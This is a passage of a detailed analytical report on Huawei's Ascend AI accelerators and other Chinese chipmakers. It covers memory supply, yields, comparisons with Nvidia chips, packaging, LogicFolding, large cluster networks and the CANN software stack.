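The specifications support this. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei's first card with the chip has 112 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Both figures are exactly an eighth lower, which would fit a chip with eight identical memory modules, one of them disabled. Each module would then supply 200 gigabytes per second, compared with about 256 for even the slowest HBM2 stack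 and about 1,200 for a good HBM3E stack. CXMT's fastest LPDDR could provide the full 1.6 terabytes per second over about 1,200 data lines, slightly more than the 1,024 in a single HBM3E stack.

Epoch AI says the memory could also be a custom design between LPDDR and HBM, since Huawei does not need to follow an industry standard if it buys from one supplier. A teardown would show which type it is.

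HiZQ 2.0 is much more likely to be real HBM. Its four stacks supply about 1 terabyte per second each, which LPDDR can't approach in so small a space. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 or 96 gigabytes at the same bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version uses stacks of 8 DRAM dies instead of 12, which would be easier for CXMT to make. But Huawei's brand name doesn't prove that the DRAM inside is Chinese. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory.

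Huawei is also developing a custom HBM, which it will present at the ISSCC chip conference in February 2027, according to IT之家's *华为将在 ISSCC 2027 展示五层混合键合 HBM、逻辑芯片 3D 堆叠等先进技术* (2026). The design bonds five whole wafers together, copper to copper, without solder. It has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4, so it could reach a high bandwidth with slower DRAM, which would suit CXMT.

The weakness of bonding whole wafers is low yield, because the process joins every die on them, including the bad ones, as Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) explains. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work, 59% of the stacks contain only good dies. At 80% the share falls to 33%, and at the 35% that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies, it falls to about 0.5%. Spare circuits could rescue some faulty dies, but this method needs a much higher share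 of working dies than CXMT seems to achieve now. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) notes that Huawei hasn't revealed the yield, who makes the memory, or whether the 960DT will use it.

### What slower memory costs

A chip has to fetch data before it can calculate with it. If it does both at once, the time for a piece of work is at least:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

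The 950PR can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and fetch 1.6 terabytes per second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must therefore do about 625 operations for every byte it fetches. The 950DT fetches 4 terabytes per second, so it needs about 250.

Answering a user's request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It fetches each of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and uses it for every token in the prompt, with two operations per token. An 8-bit weight is one byte, so a prompt of more than about 310 tokens is enough to use the 950PR's full computing capacity. Prompts often run to thousands of tokens, so slow memory has little effect on prefill speed. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill.

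In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. If the weights on one chip take up 80 gigabytes, fetching them takes 50 milliseconds on the 950PR and 20 on the 950DT, so each user gets at most 20 tokens per second on the first chip and 50 on the second. A chip serving many users together can fetch the weights once for all of them, but each user has a separate KV cache, so long conversations still run slowly.

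Training falls in between. Its big matrix multiplications process many tokens at once, as prefill does, and depend mostly on arithmetic speed. But the chip also has to save intermediate results, read them back and update every weight, which takes only a few operations per byte. If these steps took 20% of the training time on a 950DT, they would take two and a half times as long on a 950PR, and the whole run would take 30% longer.

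Slow memory is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training. The model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work is decode. If a 950DT spent half its time generating answers and half on training like the example above, the same job would take about 1.9 times as long on a 950PR. Developers could instead generate answers on 950DTs and do the other training work on 950PRs, if they could get enough of both. These illustrations use peak speeds, and Huawei hasn't published training results that would show the actual slowdown.

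### Ways to use less HBM

The simplest way around the HBM shortage is to use LPDDR instead, as Huawei's 950PR does. LPDDR needs less than a third as much wafer area per bit as HBM, so the 128 gigabytes on a 950PR use about as much wafer area as 40 gigabytes of HBM would at a leading manufacturer. At CXMT's yields, the same area would produce only about 17 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI finds no further LPDDR-based chips in Huawei's plans through 2029, but Huawei could change those plans if the shortage lasts.

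A system can also combine HBM with LPDDR. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK hynix's Jaesik Lee suggested keeping the KV cache in HBM during inference and moving other data to LPDDR. Lee thought training was different, because it needs both high bandwidth and large capacity. Tanj Bennett of SemiAnalysis questioned whether ever taller HBM stacks were worth the manufacturing capacity they use, since the memory in a 20-high stack is slower on average than ordinary DDR5.

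Chipmakers could also bond DRAM directly onto the processor, which gives many short connections. Chinese researchers have proposed this with older 14 nm logic, but no Chinese foundry has shown that it can mass-produce such a chip. Zakaria lists several other memory technologies but considers none close to adoption.

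## How do Chinese accelerators compare with Nvidia's?

Huawei designs its accelerators around the wafers and memory it can get. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, though it has nearly twice the memory and reads from it slightly faster. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is about 17 times as fast as the 950DT at 8-bit calculations.

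The table also includes Nvidia's B300 and the chips on Huawei's September 2026 roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* describes the roadmap. Speeds are peak dense rates in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Date | Process | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
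| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4N | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | TSMC 4NP | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | TSMC N3P | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 7 nm class | 0.75 | no FP8 | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT (planned) | Early 2027 | SMIC N+3, expected | – | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
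| Ascend 970 (planned) | 2028 | SMIC N+4, probably | – | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 (planned, preliminary) | 2029 | Not announced | – | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Some of these entries are disputed or have changed. *Ascend 910*, a reference page, lists SMIC as the maker of the 910C's logic dies, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies. The page draws on Huawei's white paper for its figures on the 950. Nvidia now gives Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, down from 22 in earlier figures.

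Published comparisons often mix dense and sparse speeds. Huawei's 2027 chip, the 960DT, has almost the same dense speed as Nvidia's H200 from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* makes the 960DT look half as fast by comparing its dense 2 PFLOPS with the H200's sparse 4 PFLOPS.

### The gap depends on the measure

This table divides the figures for each Nvidia chip by those for the 950DT. A number below 1 means that Huawei's chip is ahead.

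| Measure | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 8-bit speed | 1.9 | 4.8 | 17 |
| 4-bit speed | – | 7.5 | 17 |
| Memory capacity | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Links to other chips | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Rubin's lead is much larger at 8 bits than at 16 because Nvidia built it mainly for low-precision work. Its speed more than quadruples from 16 bits to 8, while that of Huawei's 950DT roughly doubles. Huawei does best on links between chips. However, its figure is the amount of data a chip can send into a shared network, and congestion further along that network may slow the data down.

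Epoch AI expected Nvidia's chips to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's at 4-bit precision in 2027, but it made that forecast before Huawei moved the 960DT's release up by three quarters, to the first quarter of that year. At that precision, Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT and only 4.4 times as fast as the 960PR, a chip for processing prompts that Huawei plans for the third quarter. Huawei says the chips will be available in those quarters, but it may not have many of them.

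Huawei's lag in years also varies by measure. Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell chip from late 2024, has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which the 960DT would pass a little over two years later. In 4-bit computing speed, the 970 would overtake the B200 after three to four years. In 8-bit speed, no Ascend would overtake it until the 980 in 2029, four to five years later. The bandwidth target may also be the hardest to meet with Chinese parts, since Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory.

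The gap in memory bandwidth widened from 2.5 times, for the 910C against the B200, to 4.8 times, for the 950DT against Rubin. The trend had looked better for China in mid-2025, when Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap in 16-bit performance between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a year, against 13% elsewhere, and they thought the next generation might reach parity if that continued, although export controls on HBM were an obstacle.

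Peak speeds also overstate how close the Ascend comes to Nvidia's chips. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's tests put its performance at about 60%. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which would mean that the 910C reached about 80% of its own peak. If DeepSeek instead compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached less than 60% of its own peak, because other tests found that the H100 reaches only 70 to 75% of its peak.

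### Price and power

Chinese chips used to be competitive on price. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's 910B, at about $16,000, gave as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the H100 at its original retail price of $44,000. For newer chips, Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

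Those assumptions are now too favourable to Huawei. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or at least $36,000, for a 950DT. The B300 therefore gives almost seven times as much 4-bit speed and 1.8 times as much bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is a much better buy at about $12,000. For 8-bit work that doesn't depend on memory, the B300 gives only about 1.6 times as much speed per dollar as the 950PR. However, Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, so Huawei doesn't have to match its price to sell everything it makes.

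Power use is harder to compare because Huawei has published few figures. Its first 950PR card, the Atlas 350, draws under 600 watts and does 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or at least 1.3 trillion per watt. Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1,400 watts, which works out to about 3.6 trillion operations per watt. Its older H100 does 2.8 trillion per watt.

Rubin widens this gap too. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts each including cooling and all other site power. That is 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second for every watt the site draws. If a site full of Atlas 350 cards drew twice their rated power, it would get about a tenth as much per watt. Nvidia's figure is for a well-run site using Nvidia's power-management system, so the difference in practice could be smaller.

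### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². With 40% less silicon for arithmetic, the 950DT is slower than the 910C at 16 bits, at 547 trillion operations per second against 752 trillion. It adds 8-bit and 4-bit formats and support for a programming style closer to Nvidia's.

Large dies were practical for Huawei while TSMC was making them, but the 950 depends on SMIC, where yield is a bigger problem. At the 0.26 defects per square centimetre assumed earlier, about 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. One wafer would then give enough dies for 7 large-die chips or 25 small-die ones. Each small-die chip is slower, but together they would provide about 2.6 times as much 16-bit computing power. With no defects, they would provide only 1.3 times as much.

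Huawei also appears to be selling imperfect dies. According to *Ascend 910*, the two dies together have 36 cores for matrix arithmetic. Huawei offers the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of them working, and the 950PR with 32 or 28. The Atlas 350 uses the 28-core version.

Switching off faulty cores could raise yield substantially. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies have no defects and another 37% have exactly one. If Huawei could use every die with a single defect, its usable yield would roughly double to 72%. The real gain must be smaller, because some defects will fall in circuits the chip can't work without.

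The Atlas 350 is equivalent to 0.41 of an H100 in speed, rather than the 0.5 that Huawei's rounded figure of 1 PFLOPS suggests. If all 750,000 950PRs expected in 2026 were 28-core versions, Huawei's output for the year would be about 75,000 H100-equivalents lower than Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000.

### What larger packages can add

Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to be 3.5 times as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit calculations, but SMIC's N+4 process is expected to increase transistor density by only 20%. Epoch AI concludes that most of the extra speed must come from putting more silicon in each package.

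The 960DT looks like an example of this. It has twice the speed and memory of the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects it to use the same N+3 process. Two pairs of 400 mm² dies and eight memory stacks instead of four would match those figures. Huawei hasn't confirmed the layout, and the chip could use larger dies instead.

If the process gave a 20% gain, the 970 would still need a 2.9-fold improvement from other sources. Getting all of that from extra silicon would take about 2,300 mm² of logic per chip, or nearly six of today's dies, though higher clock speeds and better circuits could reduce that area. Huawei has also changed its targets, from 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits in its 2025 roadmap to 3.6 at 8 bits and 14 at 4 bits in the new one. The change helps with running models in 4-bit formats but slightly reduces 8-bit training speed.

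Bigger packages also fail more often. The 950DT has two AI dies, two input/output dies and four memory stacks. If each of these eight parts is attached successfully 99% of the time, the rate used earlier, 92% of packages work. Doubling the number of parts would lower that to 85%, and each failure would waste twice as much silicon and scarce memory.

A larger package makes each accelerator faster, but it doesn't get more computing power out of a wafer. A 970 with three times as much logic as a 950 would mean Huawei gets roughly a third as many chips from the same number of wafers. The larger chip would mainly help because fewer would have to work together on a training run.

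Nvidia is enlarging its packages as well. TSMC plans to make packages 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. To catch up through packaging, Huawei's suppliers would have to improve faster than TSMC while also making up for silicon that is half as dense.

### The other Chinese designers

Huawei makes about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce, according to Epoch AI. If that holds for 2026, the other designers will make about 220,000 H100-equivalents. If their chips were all as fast as Cambricon's, which counts as 0.26 to 0.35 of an H100 depending on the number format, that would be 630,000 to 850,000 chips.

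The companies behind them take different approaches:

- Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designs processors specifically for neural networks, as Huawei does.
- Hygon makes server processors based on technology it licensed from the American company AMD, and also sells GPU-style accelerators.
- Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, designs GPUs for both graphics and AI.
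- MetaX, a start-up founded by former AMD engineers, designs GPUs mainly for data centres.
- Baidu's Kunlun and Alibaba's T-Head design chips for their parent companies' data centres and also sell to outside customers.
- Biren designs GPUs for data centres.

If these seven companies shared the remaining 20% equally, each would have about 3% of Chinese-made computing power. The actual split is surely uneven, and shares of sales would differ because prices vary widely.

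Chinese chip designers need wafers and memory as well as a good design. Biren's BR100 of 2022 had a 16-bit peak of 1,024 trillion operations per second, slightly above the H100's, but Biren lost access to TSMC and so never made the chip in large numbers. The smaller designers now compete with Huawei for wafers and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028 as its rivals grow.

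The smaller designers have plenty of potential customers. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company couldn't make enough chips even for China. Moore Threads and the cloud company JD Cloud have announced plans for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times. That cluster would take about an eighth of what the smaller designers can make in a year, if the estimate above is about right.

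Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from about 90% before the export controls. Jensen Huang put it at 50% in May 2025, and in May 2026 he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, as Daily Sabah reports. He was arguing against export controls, and Washington had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for China in the previous six months, so he probably understated how much Nvidia could have sold.

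### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding, the stacking method in Huawei's Kirin 9050 phone chip, is the company's longer-term way of compensating for SMIC's lower transistor density. Designers split a single block of logic between two layers, so signals have to cross between them constantly, whereas each layer in HBM is a more or less complete memory die.

LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding because the solder bumps that join many HBM stacks are too large and too far apart. Hybrid bonding presses two polished surfaces together so that their tiny copper pads join directly. A signal can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, so shortening that path allows a higher clock speed. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal along the way, which saves power and space.

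For the phone chip, Huawei reports a 13% higher peak clock speed and 41% lower power use at the same performance. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* says "there's little new here", and other companies already stack dies, including AMD in its MI450X accelerator. But stacking can still help Huawei, which has fewer ways to make its chips denser.

Folding makes it harder to supply an AI chip with data. An ordinary accelerator exchanges data with its memory through the edges of its logic dies. Doubling a die's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge. Stacking a second layer of logic adds arithmetic but no edge, so the chip would spend more time waiting for data. Huawei proposes bonding memory to the face of the logic die, where the number of connections can grow with the die's area. That would need new memory as well as new logic,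 and memory works less well when it gets hot.

### Why Ascend has to wait until 2030

Yield is one reason the first folded Ascend, the 990, isn't planned until 2030. If manufacturers bond whole wafers, as in Huawei's custom HBM, both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work at the 70% yield assumed earlier (0.7 × 0.7), before counting bonding failures. With 800 mm² dies, which yield 12% at the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks would work.

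That comparison slightly understates Huawei's prospects, because its current AI dies are about 400 mm². At 35% yield, about one stack in eight would work. For half of them to work, SMIC would have to cut its defect density by roughly two thirds, from 0.26 to 0.09 defects per square centimetre. It has four years to do so, and switching off defective cores would help.

Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of the loss. Two wafers of 800 mm² dies at 12% yield contain about 15 good dies, enough for 7 stacks, while bonding the wafers untested would give about one working stack. But placing dies one at a time makes very fine connections harder to line up, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers.

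Heat is another obstacle. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) calls it the sharpest concern about Huawei's approach but argues that folding can work. He Tingbo, who wrote the article, has also said that preventing overheating and developing suitable design software are still challenges.

Huawei's own figures suggest why a phone chip can handle the heat from folding. The folded Kirin fits the same number of transistors into about 65% of the footprint. If it uses 41% less power, it gives off about 9% less heat per square millimetre than an unfolded chip doing the same work. An Ascend designed to do twice the work in the same footprint would give off about 18% more than an unfolded one, even with the same power saving. It would also start from a much hotter design. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while the Atlas 350's 600-watt limit allows up to ten times as much heat per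 square millimetre of logic. Heat from the layer farther from the cooler would also have to pass through the other layer.

Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so its suppliers can find and fix problems on phone chips, which are small, cool and relatively cheap, before trying large ones. Huawei plans three more generations of folded phone chips before the first folded Ascend.

### The tools and the density target

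Chinese companies can still buy much of the equipment that folding requires. EV Group of Austria makes the main machines for bonding whole wafers, and Besi of the Netherlands leads in machines that bond individual dies. Epoch AI finds that US export controls cover neither type. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% earlier that year, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers are investing in this technology. But Besi sells other machines too, so the increase doesn't show how much bonding equipment is for Huawei.

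Export controls cover the machines that fill through-silicon vias with metal and some of the machines that etch the vias. A stack of three or more layers would need many more vias than a two-layer stack, because signals have to pass through the middle layers. Naura introduced a Chinese hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, which could matter if Washington extends the controls to hybrid bonding equipment.

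Huawei may need only two layers to reach its 2031 target, a density "equivalent" to a 1.4 nm process, although Epoch AI treats a third as necessary in its list of tools. By Huawei's way of counting, the target is 400 million transistors per mm². Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of 164 million for SMIC's future N+5 process becomes about 223 million by the same count, so two full layers would reach 445 million. Two layers of N+4 would reach only about 375 million. SMIC's progress with N+5 could therefore matter as much as whether Huawei can add a third layer.

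Nvidia is expected to stack logic before Huawei does, in its Feynman chip, which is due in 2028 and will reportedly use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint if both of its layers use that process, compared with 137 million for an unfolded Ascend on N+4. Folding the Ascend in 2030 could raise its density to about 275 million on N+4, or nearly 330 million on N+5. That would reduce Feynman's advantage from almost fourfold to between 1.5 and 1.8 times, but Nvidia could be selling Feynman's successor by then.

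## Can clusters of Chinese chips train a frontier model?

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them over its fastest network. Its main 2025 system connects 384 accelerators and a newer design connects 8,192, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72. Huawei and China Telecom have both trained large language models on thousands of Ascend chips. The largest run whose total computation can be calculated from published figures used about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 100,000-chip H100 run in the first section.

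### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips

The network a training run needs depends on how engineers divide the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips each calculate part of every layer and must combine their results before the next layer can start. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold separate copies of the model, work on different text and exchange updates once per training step. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the traffic for a Huawei model with two trillion parameters. Splitting layers and long texts among chips produced 97% of the traffic. Data parallelism produced only about 1%, but that traffic usually had to travel furthest.

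CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 2025 system, gives each chip almost equally fast access to all the others. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe the wiring:

1. Each server holds eight Ascend 910C accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips.
2. Each switch chip has 16 links out of the server, and each link goes to a different second-tier switch chip in a separate rack.
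3. Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, one for each of the system's 48 servers.

Data travelling between two servers therefore passes through only one second-tier switch. The links out of a server can carry as much as the links inside it, so all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at once (a "non-blocking" network). Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer.

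CloudMatrix needs a lot of hardware to connect its chips. It has 336 switch chips in its servers and 112 in the second tier, which together outnumber its accelerators. Four of its 16 racks hold only switches. Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes per second, less than half of what Nvidia's Blackwell can send inside its rack. But CloudMatrix has over five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack, so its total bandwidth is about 150 terabytes per second, compared with 65 for the Nvidia rack.

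Huawei's connection technology, UnifiedBus, uses the same protocol for links between processors and accelerators, between neighbouring accelerators and between servers. An ordinary AI server uses a different kind of link for each and has to translate between them. CloudMatrix still needs two other networks, one to reach other CloudMatrix systems and one for storage and management.

### The 8,192-chip design

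Huawei can't enlarge CloudMatrix just by adding servers, because a switch chip with 48 ports can reach only 48 of them. A third tier of switches would solve that, but at a high price. In a fully switched network, Liao and colleagues estimate, the network takes 67% of the system's cost. Their alternative, UB-Mesh, cuts this to 20% by wiring most chips directly to each other. Epoch AI describes it as the design behind the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It has three levels:

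- A rack holds 64 chips in an eight-by-eight grid. Each chip has a direct link to the seven others in its row and the seven in its column.
- A pod holds 16 racks in a four-by-four grid. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three in its column.
- Switches join eight of these 1,024-chip pods.

Chips can pass on data for one another, so any two chips in a rack are at most two steps apart.

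Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second per chip for the Atlas 950, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 terabyte per second in each direction. This is injection bandwidth, the total that a chip can send over all its links. Much less can go to any one destination. In UB-Mesh, each chip has 72 lanes, and 16 of them lead out of the rack, so a rack of 64 chips has 1,024 outgoing lanes. Direct links to six other racks use 768 of these, which leaves 256 for the switches between pods, or four per chip. The table shows what this would mean if the Atlas 950 divides its links in the same way.

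| Destination | Lanes per chip | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |
| Everything outside the rack | 16 | about 220 GB/s |
| Other pods | 4 | about 56 GB/s |
| One directly linked chip in the same rack | about 4 | about 56 GB/s |

By these figures, a chip in Huawei's design would have less bandwidth to a distant pod than the 100 gigabytes per second that a Blackwell chip has to another rack. Inside its own rack, a Blackwell chip can send its full 900 gigabytes per second to any single chip. Huawei's routing method can raise the bandwidth between two chips by sending data along several paths at once, if other traffic isn't using them. Huawei hasn't published the Atlas 950's bandwidth between pairs of chips or between the system's two halves, so outsiders can't check how much this helps.

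The UB-Mesh design works well if software keeps the heaviest traffic local. Tensor parallelism usually involves 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, which fit in one rack. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, training on UB-Mesh was at most 7% slower than on a fully switched network, with 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. Even with 64,000 chips, each chip kept over 95% of the speed it had in a small cluster.

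These results come from Huawei's own simulator, which the company checked against prototype hardware. They may also be too favourable for current Chinese models. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many small networks, called experts. The simulated models had at most 32 experts per layer, but recent Chinese ones have 256 or more. Sending tokens to experts on distant chips would put more load on the links with the least bandwidth.

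### What Huawei has shown so far

In July 2026, Huawei displayed a 1,024-chip version of its 8,192-chip machine. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, in *华为全联接大会* (2026), gives the smaller version's speed as 1 exaFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second) at 8-bit precision. It occupies 16 cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). Sixteen cabinets of 64 chips make one UB-Mesh pod, so the July machine could demonstrate the direct links within a pod but not the switches that join eight pods. Huawei had planned to sell the full version from the fourth quarter of 2026, and it was still preparing to show the 1,024-chip version at a conference in October.

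One rack of 72 Rubin chips has a peak of about 1.26 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, a quarter more than Huawei's 16-cabinet system. Huawei's system has 256 terabytes of memory that all its chips can address, against about 21 terabytes of HBM in the Rubin rack. But Huawei's total works out to 250 gigabytes per chip, more than an Ascend 950 carries, so it must include slower memory attached to the CPUs.

Reports disagree about how many systems customers are using. Wallstreetcn reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same number for the older CloudMatrix systems, which use 910C chips, and says only that the 950 version has entered commercial use. TechNode's version is much more likely. A thousand systems of 1,024 chips would take about a million Ascend 950s, nearly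 all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A thousand CloudMatrix systems would take 384,000 910Cs, which fits Huawei's output in 2025. ChinaTechNews reports just over 750 CloudMatrix systems.

### Optical links, power and failures

Nvidia's 72-chip racks use copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but carry fast signals only a few metres. Huawei's larger systems also need optical links, which turn electrical signals into light, usually in small plug-in modules at the edge of a circuit board. Driving a fast signal across the board to the module takes a lot of power. Near-packaged optics shortens that distance by putting the optical parts next to the chip package.

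Huawei plans to use this technology, which it calls Hi-ONE, in an Ascend 960 system with 4,096 chips. Air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions are due in the third and fourth quarters of 2027. TechNode reports that the system has 8 exaFLOPS of 8-bit compute and a petabyte of HBM. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei designed it for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Epoch AI lists an earlier plan for a 960 system with 15,488 chips. The 4,096-chip system may replace that one or be a separate product.

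Huawei says 5,500 Hi-ONE units can replace 48,000 ordinary 800-gigabit modules, according to Wallstreetcn, or 40,000, according to TechNode. The higher number fits the specifications better, because 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second each carry as much data as 49,500 ordinary modules. The change saves 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator, and Huawei expects the system to run twice as long between failures.

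The chips alone in a full 8,192-chip Ascend 950 system would draw 4.9 megawatts if each used 600 watts, the limit for Huawei's first 950PR card. The whole site would need about twice as much. About 480 Rubin chips have the same peak 8-bit speed as this system, and by Nvidia's figures they need 1.2 megawatts including cooling. The gap may be larger, because the faster 950DT probably draws more than the 950PR card.

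Large systems also break down more often. Liao and colleagues estimate that the network of an 8,000-chip UB-Mesh system would fail once every 98.5 hours, compared with once every 13.8 hours for a fully switched network. Optical links cause about nine tenths of the failures in the switched version. Each UB-Mesh rack has a spare 65th chip that can take over if one of the others fails.

Chips and servers fail too. ChinaTechNews reports 300 hours between hardware failures for a system of about 1,000 Ascend 950s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a full 8,192-chip system would fail about every 37 hours, or about 64 times in a 100-day training run. That is manageable if restarts are quick. Liao and colleagues assume each repair takes 75 minutes, and think better monitoring could cut this to about 13.

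### What CANN does

Software largely determines how much of this hardware a training run can use. Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, first released in 2018. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that doesn't depend on one brand of chip. CANN turns their programs into work for an Ascend chip roughly like this:

1. An adapter passes the program's operations from PyTorch to CANN.
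2. A graph engine examines the whole sequence, merges operations that can run together and plans the use of memory.
3. CANN's libraries supply a tuned routine, called a kernel, for each operation. One library handles communication between chips.
4. The runtime and driver send the kernels to the chip and keep track of their progress.

CANN has layers similar to CUDA's, but its kernels cover fewer cases, fail more often and leave more of the chip idle. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, write that moving existing programs to Ascend is "almost friction-free". *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives a much less favourable account. Its team installed two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards to run them, not to train them. Both eventually worked correctly, but the team had to patch the source code twelve times, switch off several features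 that would have made the models faster, and build extra software to cope with recurring device faults.

Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault, found while preparing a run on thousands of devices. The model learned differently on different hardware even though the first calculations matched. The team compared stored intermediate results and found that one framework applied weight decay, a regular shrinking of the parameters, inconsistently. Starting the full run without this check could have wasted weeks of computing time on a worse model.

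Software can also have a large effect on speed. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, reports 18.9% utilisation on 4,000 Ascends before the team improved its software and 30.0% on about 6,000 afterwards. One of the biggest gains, about 16%, came from fixing delays in the CPUs, which had been too slow to send the accelerators new work. The team also merged small operations into larger kernels, managed memory better and overlapped communication with calculation. Huawei's engineers know the chip best, so an outside developer might have stayed near the lower figure for much longer.

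If Chinese labs used CANN more, they could expose its faults and help improve it. Frontier developers find faults in CUDA in the same way, and they also help Nvidia plan its next chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could build a similar working relationship with Chinese labs. Chinese labs are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to write efficient low-level code. Many also publish their models, which lets Huawei see new designs early. Huawei has made many parts of CANN open source, so outside developers can fix problems themselves.

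However, the work is spread across several companies' chips. *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes adapting one model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. Developers usually have to rewrite a kernel when they move it from one platform to another. As long as developers prefer Nvidia, Huawei may see few of the most demanding training runs, from which it would learn the most.

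### Models pretrained on Ascend

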